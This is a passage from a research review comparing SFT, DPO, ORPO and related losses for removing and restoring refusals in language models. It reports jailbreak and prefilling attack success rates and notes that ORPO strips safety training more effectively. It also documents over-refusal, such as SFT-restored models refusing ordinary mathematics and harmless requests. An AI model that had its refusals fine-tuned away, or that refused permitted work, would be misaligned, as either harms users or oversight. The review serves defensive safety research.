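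The first four columns of the table give the percentage of attacks that succeeded. In the first, the attacker supplies the opening words of a harmful answer. The second and third cover jailbreak prompts from two automated methods, and the fourth covers conversations that become harmful over several turns. The last two columns give accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and the percentage of XSTest questions that the model refused.

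| Model and training | Supplied opening | Jailbreaks, first method | Jailbreaks, second method | Conversations | HellaSwag | XSTest refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, original | 54.7 | 30.7 | 19.8 | 52.1 | 57.7 | 40.9 |
| Llama 3, SFT | 7.1 | 14.3 | 13.6 | 51.1 | 56.4 | 39.6 |
| Llama 3, DPO | 21.0 | 13.3 | 13.8 | 52.1 | 56.4 | 45.6 |
| Llama 3, DOOR | 5.5 | 9.3 | 9.5 | 48.9 | 56.5 | 40.7 |
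| Gemma 2, original | 34.6 | 19.0 | 9.8 | 55.4 | 53.6 | 42.2 |
| Gemma 2, SFT | 1.0 | 15.6 | 2.0 | 50.5 | 51.3 | 40.0 |
| Gemma 2, DPO | 6.0 | 14.8 | 4.8 | 44.6 | 47.8 | 43.8 |
| Gemma 2, DOOR | 0.9 | 10.6 | 1.5 | 52.5 | 50.4 | 40.7 |

SFT clearly beat DPO when the attacker supplied the opening, the situation the extra training examples simulate. Adding such examples to DPO helped less. Elsewhere the two were close. DPO did slightly better against the first jailbreak method on both models, and it did better on conversations with Gemma 2, although the six-point gap there amounts to only about six conversations. These results only weakly support the claim that DPO is generally unsuited to teaching refusal.

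The case is stronger for training a model to imitate refusals while also lowering the probability of harmful answers. DOOR, which combines the two, did better than SFT against both jailbreak methods on both models. ORPO has the same general design.

The most direct evidence for the gradient argument is the probability each model gave to the words of a refusal after a harmful opening. Training with DPO made those words less likely than they were in the original model, while training with SFT or DOOR made them much more likely. DPO had mostly changed the first few tokens of an answer, which matters little if an attacker has already written those tokens.

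On HellaSwag, a test of general ability, DPO matched SFT with Llama 3 but scored 3.5 points lower with Gemma 2. The over-refusal figures are hard to interpret. According to the paper, they cover 350 safe questions from XSTest, but that benchmark has only 250 safe questions, along with 200 unsafe ones, so some of these refusals were probably correct.

A refined version, W-DOOR, gives more weight to the words that matter most in a refusal. It reduced the success rate of attacks that supply the opening of the response to 3.4 percent on Llama 3 and 0.5 percent on Gemma 2. W-DOOR identifies those words by comparing the reference model with a preference-trained one, such as a DPO model. DPO training evidently captured something useful about refusals, even if it did not make them likely enough.

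Nguyen and colleagues provide further evidence that an imitation term and a preference term can work well together. They tested their models on 2,000 jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak, which they treat as different in kind from the training data. On Llama 3.1, 47.8 percent of the prompts succeeded after SFT and 21.8 percent after ORPO. On Gemma 2 9B, the figures were 44.2 and 3.4 percent. An imitation term therefore does not rule out generalization, but without a DPO run we can't tell whether a loss with no such term would have done better.

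### Four losses on familiar and unfamiliar questions

The most relevant comparison for the overfitting claim is in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2026), which tests DPO, ORPO and KTO against proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO is a reinforcement learning method that trains a model on its own answers, using scores from a separate reward model. Each method started from a first-generation LLaMA 7B that had learned to follow instructions but had no dedicated safety training. The training data combined about 9,700 general examples with 10,800 from PKU-SafeRLHF, chosen so that one answer in each pair was labelled safe and the other unsafe.

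The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts that got a harmful answer. "Familiar" prompts come from a held-out part of PKU-SafeRLHF, and the other two sets come from different sources. A larger Llama model judged the answers, and its safety labels agreed with human labels 98 percent of the time. The paper's starting figures for Qwen2 appear to be misprinted, and the paper reports no PPO run for that model.

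| Training | LLaMA, familiar | LLaMA, BeaverTails | LLaMA, DataAdvisor | Qwen2, familiar | Qwen2, BeaverTails | Qwen2, DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 19.5 | 58.1 | 91.3 | | | |
| PPO | 5.2 | 17.9 | 2.0 | | | |
| DPO | 1.5 | 11.0 | 2.4 | 7.3 | 42.4 | 42.1 |
| KTO | 4.0 | 28.6 | 34.3 | 1.7 | 16.9 | 15.8 |
| ORPO | 8.5 | 41.6 | 45.8 | 10.8 | 47.6 | 59.8 |

ORPO was the weakest of the trained methods in every column. On LLaMA, its rate of harmful answers rose from 8.5 percent on familiar prompts to more than 40 percent on the others, while DPO's stayed at 11 percent or below. Overfitting would produce this pattern. Copying unsafe answers is unlikely to explain it, because every selected pair had one answer labelled safe. Janiak and colleagues suggest that the SFT component of ORPO's loss may be responsible.

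The Qwen2 results weaken the case. DPO has no imitation term, yet its rate on Qwen2 also rose from 7.3 to about 42 percent on both unfamiliar sets. KTO has no imitation term either, and it generalized much better than DPO on Qwen2 but much worse on LLaMA. Leaving out the imitation term is therefore not enough to make a loss generalize well. ORPO's learning rate was also eight times DPO's, and nobody trained these models with ORPO's preference term alone.

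The study offers some evidence that DPO's low unsafety scores did not come from nonsense or bare refusals. It separately measured how often a model that declined a harmful request also offered guidance or a better alternative, relative to a reference answer. On the two unfamiliar sets, the LLaMA model trained with DPO met this standard 63 and 75 percent of the time, compared with 23 and 19 percent for ORPO. All the trained models refused few harmless prompts, but these prompts were ordinary instructions, not questions designed to look dangerous.

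### Teaching safety without imitation

Zhang and colleagues cite SafeDPO as support for their view that a loss based on the margin generalizes better. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, designed this method for data in which people have marked the more helpful answer in each pair and labelled every answer safe or unsafe. If the more helpful answer is unsafe and the other is safe, SafeDPO swaps them. If both are unsafe, it discards the pair. For each pair with one safe and one unsafe answer, the loss is

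−log σ(β(margin − reference margin) − Δ),

where Δ is an extra safety margin.

SafeDPO's main experiments used a Δ of 10 and a β of 0.1, so a pair's weight stays above 0.5 until the margin has grown by 100 nats. SafeDPO therefore avoids much of the early fading that is a problem for the Berkeley team, without using an imitation term. A Δ of 50 made the model less helpful, which Kim and colleagues attribute to a push against unsafe answers that hardly weakens.

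The DPO variants all started from the same 7-billion-parameter SFT model and were trained on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K. An automated safety model judged their answers to held-out questions.

| Training | Harmless answers, Δ = 0 | Harmless answers, Δ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, more helpful answer preferred | 38.6% | 51.6% |
| DPO, same pairs, but only those whose preferred answer is safe | 50.5% | 62.1% |
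| DPO, less harmful answer preferred | 76.8% | 93.9% |
| SafeDPO | | 97.2% |

The third row most resembles Zhang and colleagues' use of safe-rlhf, since both answers in a pair may be unsafe and the preferred one is only less so. DPO did fairly well with such pairs and much better with the added margin. Kim and colleagues report that the figure for SafeDPO was already high with Δ at zero, but they do not give the exact number. The pairs and the fading of the signal therefore both seem to matter, even when the form of the loss barely changes.

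Human raters judged 94.3 percent of SafeDPO's answers safe, up from 43 percent for the SFT model it started from. They rated only 49.9 percent helpful, down from 86.8 percent, though most of that drop may come from refusing harmful requests. On XSTest, SafeDPO gave no harmful answers to the unsafe prompts but refused 12.4 percent of the safe ones. A model trained with DPO to prefer the less harmful answer refused only 4 percent of the safe prompts, but 18.5 percent of its answers to the unsafe prompts were harmful.

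Kim and colleagues' results show that a model can become safe on plain harmful questions without a separate imitation term, if it has been through SFT first. This counts against the stronger form of the Berkeley team's claim. The results don't show that imitation overfits, because the SFT model was the common starting point, not a model trained to imitate only safe answers, and they did not test ORPO.

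### Whether the results conflict

Of these studies, only the one by Zhang and colleagues restored refusals that someone had deliberately broken. The Berkeley team strengthened models that already refused, while Janiak, Kim and Nguyen and their colleagues taught refusal to models with little or no safety training. A broken model may still recognise harmful requests, so it may need only a general push towards safer answers, which DPO can give without making the model copy an exact answer. A model that has never learned to refuse may need more help learning what to say.

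The tests also differ. Zhang and colleagues asked plain harmful questions. The versions of Llama 3.1 that DPO restored might still comply if an attacker supplied the opening of a harmful answer, since this is where DPO did worst in the Berkeley tests. Both results can be true, because DPO may be better at restoring ordinary refusals from mixed data, while imitating good refusals may protect better against attacks that get past the first few words.

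DPO can fail badly when a model starts out compliant. Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, describe a Brazilian Portuguese model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained from scratch. Three attempts with DPO, across two generations of the model, did not stop it from complying with harmful requests. In one attempt, the training margin metric reached a perfect 1.0, but the model's answers did not change. SFT on dedicated safety data then worked. On 218 held-out safety questions, the confidence interval for the final model's rate of safe answers had a lower bound of 94.1 percent. The DPO and SFT runs used different data, so the loss may not be the only cause.

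Like Menezes and colleagues' failed runs, DPO in Zhang and colleagues' experiments failed to restore the two versions of Llama 3.1 that LoRA and QLoRA had broken. If the margins on the training pairs rose there too, the model had learned to rank the answers without changing what it wrote. An imitation term should help most in that case, because it trains the model to produce the preferred answer. With the same data, ORPO and plain SFT through LoRA both made these two versions much safer.

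## How far data, settings and scoring explain the gap

Zhang and colleagues used different data for breaking refusals and for restoring them, tested the two on different numbers of models, and counted different kinds of answers as success. A sceptic could argue that these differences, rather than the losses, made ORPO look best at breaking refusals and DPO best at restoring them.

The data and scoring may explain much of DPO's lead at restoring refusals. They are a weak explanation for the result at breaking refusals, where ORPO beat DPO under the same conditions.

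### What changed along with the goal

| | SFT and the preference losses | ORPO and DPO | Breaking and restoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | About 7 times higher for SFT | Same | Same |
| Software library | Different | Same | Same |
| Starting model | Same | Same | Original; already broken |
| Type of pair | Same, but SFT uses only the preferred answer | Same | Harmful answer and stock refusal; safer and less safe answer |
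| Number of pairs | Same | Same | 390; 500 or 950 |
| Models tested | Same | Same | Four; two |
| Answers that count as success | Same | Same | Harmful ones; all others |

Within each task, ORPO and DPO had the same conditions, so ranking them is fair. The claim that their ranking reverses depends on comparing the tasks, and most of the conditions differed from one task to the other.

The type of preference pair probably matters most. The preferred answers in the breaking data do exactly what an attacker wants, while those in the restoring data only had to be safer than the alternative. If ORPO always makes a model answer like the preferred answers and DPO always pushes it away from the dispreferred ones, ORPO would work better with the first type of pair and DPO with the second, whether the goal was to break refusals or restore them. ORPO might work better than DPO in both directions if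 the restoring data contained plain refusals.

ORPO's success in the experiment with swapped labels fits this account, but Zhang and colleagues did not run DPO on the swapped pairs. They acknowledge in their limitations section that "the fine-tuning data itself is equally critical".

The amount of training differed too. Every run made five passes through its data, so a model saw 1,950 pairs when its refusals were being broken, 2,500 when they were being restored with hh-rlhf and 4,750 when they were being restored with safe-rlhf. Restoring worked better with safe-rlhf than with hh-rlhf, which would fit if DPO simply needs more training. But that probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because DPO remained weak at breaking refusals even when Zhang and colleagues increased the breaking data thirtyfold.

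The test questions also matched the breaking data better than the restoring data. Zhang and colleagues sorted the questions into the categories of their breaking dataset and dropped those that did not fit. The restoring dataset, safe-rlhf, has 19 categories, but none covers legal, financial or medical advice, which account for 255 of the 1,900 test questions. This would put ORPO at a particular disadvantage in restoring only if imitation carries over less well to new topics.

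The evidence that DPO is much better than ORPO at repairing a thoroughly broken model comes from Llama 3.1 trained on safe-rlhf. On Gemma 2, DPO's lead with the same data was only 0.03. Meta had used DPO in Llama 3.1's original safety training, which may have made the effects of that training unusually easy to restore with DPO, though nobody has tested this.

### Learning rates and single runs

The higher learning rate for SFT affects how SFT compares with the other losses, but not how ORPO compares with DPO. Unequal rates can also be fair. *Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) tuned SFT and DPO separately for a fair comparison and chose a rate 20 times higher for SFT. Zhang and colleagues report no tuning, which is the weakness in their comparison.

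Using the same learning rate for both losses can be unfair for the same reason. *Data Diversification Methods In Alignment Enhance Math Performance In LLMs* (2025) found that ORPO's recommended learning rate significantly degraded performance in mathematics. The alternatives it tried were at least 16 times lower, and the best one depended on how the training data had been generated. The rate that Zhang and colleagues used for both losses might have suited ORPO on the data for breaking refusals and DPO on the data for restoring them. This is unlikely, but only tuning the rate for each loss on each dataset can rule it out.

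Each of their scores also comes from a single training run, and scores can vary with the random seed alone. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026), two DPO runs on a 3-billion-parameter model, differing only in their seed, scored 16.5 and 12.4 on the same test. The ranking of methods also changed with model size. SFT improved a 1.5-billion-parameter model by 23.2 points and DPO improved it by 17.9, but on a 7-billion-parameter model the gains were 0.6 for SFT and 8.0 for DPO.

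DPO's 0.03 lead on Gemma 2 could easily be due to the random seed. ORPO's lead over DPO in breaking refusals is much harder to explain that way, because it was much larger and appeared on all four models.

### What counts as success

An attempt to break refusals succeeds on a test question only if the model gives a harmful answer, while an attempt to restore them succeeds if the model gives anything else, including a refusal, a useful harmless reply, an evasion or gibberish. A loss that damages a model's writing will therefore look worse at breaking refusals and better at restoring them.

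Suppose one loss breaks a model to an unsafety score of 0.80 and restores it to 0.40. A second loss has the same effects but also turns 30 percent of all answers into nonsense, which the scoring counts as safe. Its scores would be 0.56 and 0.28, so it would seem weaker at breaking and stronger at restoring, although the nonsense made it worse at both. DPO's results show the same pattern of weaker breaking and stronger restoring.

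There is no sign that this happened when DPO was used to break refusals, because the models' average general ability rose slightly. It is more reasonable to suspect it when DPO was used to restore them. DPO with safe-rlhf lowered Llama 3.1's average score on the four general ability tests by 7.9 points, which is equivalent to losing about 32 points on one test. A model that had scored 75 on the mathematics test and then refused two fifths of the problems would lose roughly that much.

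The restored models' loss of ability is consistent with indiscriminate refusal but does not prove it. Answers in the wrong format could cause the same loss, as they did when LoRA was used to break models, and Zhang and colleagues do not report the restored models' scores on each test. A loss of ability also does not always come with fewer harmful answers, since DPO reduced the ability of the Llama 3.1 version that LoRA had broken without making it any safer.

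Small changes in ability are even weaker evidence. All 28 mathematics scores that Zhang and colleagues list for original and broken models are multiples of 1/64, which suggests that the test had only 64 questions. One more or one fewer correct answer would move the overall average by 0.4 points, so the loss of about one point on Gemma 2 after DPO could be noise.

The near-zero unsafety scores are suspicious. The original Gemma 2, which refused very firmly, still gave 41 unsafe answers. After DPO, three of the broken versions of Llama 3.1 gave almost no unsafe answers, even though the test included legal and medical questions that a helpful model would often try to answer. Blanket refusal or empty text would explain this more easily than restored judgment. Reading a few dozen of the answers would probably show which explanation is right.

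### Models that pass by refusing everything

Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) show in *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal* how much a test with only harmful questions can miss. Their method edits a small part of a model to make it refuse one category of request. For comparison, they trained six Llama and Gemma chat models by plain SFT on about 700 harmful prompts per category, each answered with a stock refusal. The training data contained no harmless prompts.

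Across 30 combinations of model and category, the SFT models refused 93 to 100 percent of new harmful prompts. They also refused 18.6 to 99.2 percent of harmless ones, while the original models refused at most 1.4 percent. The harmless prompts included a request for three adjectives that describe a day. The table gives the percentage of prompts that Gemma 3 4B refused.

| Category | Harmful, before | Harmful, after | Harmless, before | Harmless, after |
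|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 34.8 | 99.8 | 0.4 | 57.0 |
| Hate | 64.6 | 99.6 | 0.4 | 18.6 |
| Health | 4.6 | 99.4 | 0.4 | 83.4 |
| Legal | 1.0 | 99.2 | 0.4 | 90.8 |
| Sexual | 8.0 | 99.6 | 0.4 | 68.6 |

All five versions look nearly perfect when tested only on harmful prompts. Llama 3.1 8B did worse, refusing over 90 percent of harmless prompts no matter which category it was trained on. Kasliwal and colleagues call such a model unusable "despite passing harmful-only safety acceptance tests".

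Zhang and colleagues' data for restoring refusals also contained nothing to teach a model to keep answering ordinary requests, because they sampled both public datasets by category of harm. Kasliwal and colleagues' baseline shows what that study's test could have missed, but not what DPO did to its models. Kasliwal and colleagues used SFT and started from models whose refusals were intact.

In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) come closer to restoring refusals. They started with "uncensored" versions of Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, which complied with 78 to 91 percent of harmful requests. They trained both models by SFT on refusals, mixed with about 22,000 ordinary instructions meant to prevent over-refusal. They also trained the Llama model on the same data with reinforcement learning. The table shows the Llama results as percentages.

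| Training | Harmful requests answered, three benchmarks | School mathematics refused | Database tasks refused | Dangerous-looking harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80.0 to 85.7 | 0 | 0.8 | 16.8 |
| SFT | 0 to 1.4 | 95.8 | 99.1 | 99.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 to 8.2 | 0 | 2.1 | 98.5 |

The two restored models would look similar on a test with only harmful questions, but the SFT model refuses nearly all school mathematics and the other refuses none. The training method can therefore greatly affect over-refusal even when such a test shows little difference. Neither model was restored with DPO, so we can't tell which result DPO would resemble. The Llama 3.1 model that was broken with ORPO and restored with DPO cannot have refused as much mathematics as the SFT model, because that would have lowered its average ability score by almost 20 points, about twice the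 actual loss.

Xue and colleagues attribute over-refusal to "refusal triggers", the harmless parts of harmful requests that training also links to refusal. A request to fake a video testimonial, for example, includes a harmless request for help making a video. When they removed the harmful content from the training questions, the restored Llama refused 71 percent of what remained, up from 4 percent before training. Replacing the ordinary instructions with 248 harmless questions of this kind cut its refusals of mathematics questions to 1 percent, but its compliance with harmful requests rose to between 2 and 8 percent.

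Other studies found milder over-refusal. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, two models blocked over 90 percent of harmful prompts after safety training, but also refused more than 20 percent of prompts that only seemed toxic. The one-example repair in *Safety at One Shot* barely affected an ordinary task. Kim and colleagues found that DPO training towards less harmful answers caused little over-refusal, so DPO doesn't have to cause it, even with public comparisons like those in safe-rlhf.

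### What the sceptical case cannot explain

The ORPO and DPO runs for breaking refusals used the same data, learning rate, adapter rank, number of passes and judges, so none of these can account for the gap by itself. Nonsensical output can't account for it either, because the models trained with DPO kept their general ability.

The shared settings may still have happened to suit ORPO. DPO depends on β, whose value Zhang and colleagues do not give, and it might have broken refusals well with a different β or a higher learning rate. That is a reason to doubt that DPO is inherently bad at breaking them. But the losses behaved very differently under the same settings on four models from four developers, and that difference needs an explanation.

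ORPO and DPO also used the same settings when restoring refusals, so DPO's low scores there come from its loss too, apart from chance variation between runs. It is still unclear whether DPO would keep its lead in breaking refusals with a different type of preference pair, and whether the restored models refuse the right requests.

### The missing experiment

The most informative experiment would train models in both directions on the same pairs, each containing a plain refusal and a harmful answer, and change only which of the two is preferred. It should include SFT, DPO, ORPO and KTO. Adding DPO with an SFT term, and ORPO's preference term alone, would help separate the explanations. All the runs should use the same library and train the same layers.

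The same swap should be tried on a second set of pairs, in which both answers engage with the question but one is safer. This would separate the effect of the pair from that of the goal. The test should also include models broken with different losses, because how well DPO restored Llama 3.1 depended heavily on how the model had been broken.

Each loss needs its own learning rate for breaking refusals and another for restoring them. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) found that the best rate for SFT varied with model size and the measure of performance. Researchers should therefore set the rule for choosing the rate before seeing the results, and tune on different questions from those used for the final scores. The same paper's basic search for DPO tried nine combinations of learning rate and β. After tuning, at least three runs with different seeds would show how much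 of any gap is due to chance.

Before training, researchers should record the reference margin of every pair. During training, they should track:

- the margin, and the probability of each answer, both as a whole and for its first few words
- the total probability of a fixed set of refusals that appear in no training pair
- answers to new harmful questions, ordinary requests and harmless questions that look dangerous
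- the quality of the text, judged separately from its safety

Judges should sort answers to harmful questions into harmful compliance, refusal, safe help, evasion and nonsense. Xue and colleagues count an answer as harmful unless it contains a typical refusal phrase, so nonsense counts as harmful. Zhang and colleagues' judges would probably call the same nonsense safe. An easy additional check would be to score every answer both ways, which would pick out answers that are neither refusals nor harmful for people to read.

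The losses should also be compared when they produce the same refusal rate on harmful prompts, as Kasliwal and colleagues did for their main methods. One of their other baselines adds an adjustable amount of a refusal-strengthening update to a model's weights. On Gemma 3 4B, increasing that amount by half raised refusals of harmful health prompts from 47 to 89 percent, but it also raised refusals of harmless prompts from 4 to 40 percent. Similarly, a loss could look selective or indiscriminate depending on when training stopped.

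The next table gives what each explanation predicts for the pairs with plain refusals, unless it says otherwise.

| Explanation | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The reference model limits DPO | DPO's training signal fades before the opening words change, and sooner when the reference favours the wrong answer more strongly | Removing the reference does not help DPO break refusals |
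| Likelihood displacement | Under DPO, preferred answers lose probability and refusals outside the pairs gain it, even in breaking | Preferred answers gain probability while DPO remains weak at breaking |
| ORPO's imitation term helps | ORPO beats DPO in both directions, and adding an SFT term to DPO closes most of the gap | DPO still restores refusals better than ORPO does |
| Imitation overfits to varied safe answers | With the second set of pairs, ORPO restores refusals well on training questions but much less well than DPO on new ones | ORPO does equally badly on both because it copies unsafe preferred answers |
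| Refusal depends on a few internal directions | All losses restore refusals quickly if the signal of harm survives, and models that have lost it refuse harmless requests too | Restoring is slow although the signal is intact |
| Pretraining pulls models away from refusal | Breaking takes less training than restoring with every loss | Restoring is as quick as breaking |
| Data and scoring cause the reversal | The best loss depends on the type of pair, and DPO's lead shrinks when nonsense and over-refusal count as failures | The ranking reverses on the same pairs even with stricter scoring |

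Several of these explanations could be true at once. For example, DPO's signal might fade early, and an SFT term might compensate. Removing the reference model and adding an SFT term in separate runs would show which change helps more.

Zhang and colleagues attribute ORPO's weakness in restoring refusals to the variety of the safe answers. Stock refusals vary little, so this explanation doesn't clearly predict a reversal on the pairs with plain refusals. If the ranking still reversed on these pairs with tuned learning rates and stricter scoring, the most likely remaining cause would be the starting model, which is also DPO's reference. If ORPO did better at both breaking and restoring refusals, the reversal in the 2026 comparison would be mostly due to that comparison's data.

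Researchers could test much of this without harmful data. They could teach a model to refuse questions about a harmless subject such as cooking, then use each loss to remove and restore those refusals. This would not reproduce the depth of a developer's safety training, but it would show whether swapping only the labels reverses which loss works better.

Testing for over-refusal would need no new training if Zhang and colleagues have kept their restored models. Running XSTest's safe questions on the Llama 3.1 models whose refusals DPO restored would show whether they scored near zero on unsafety because they refuse almost everything.
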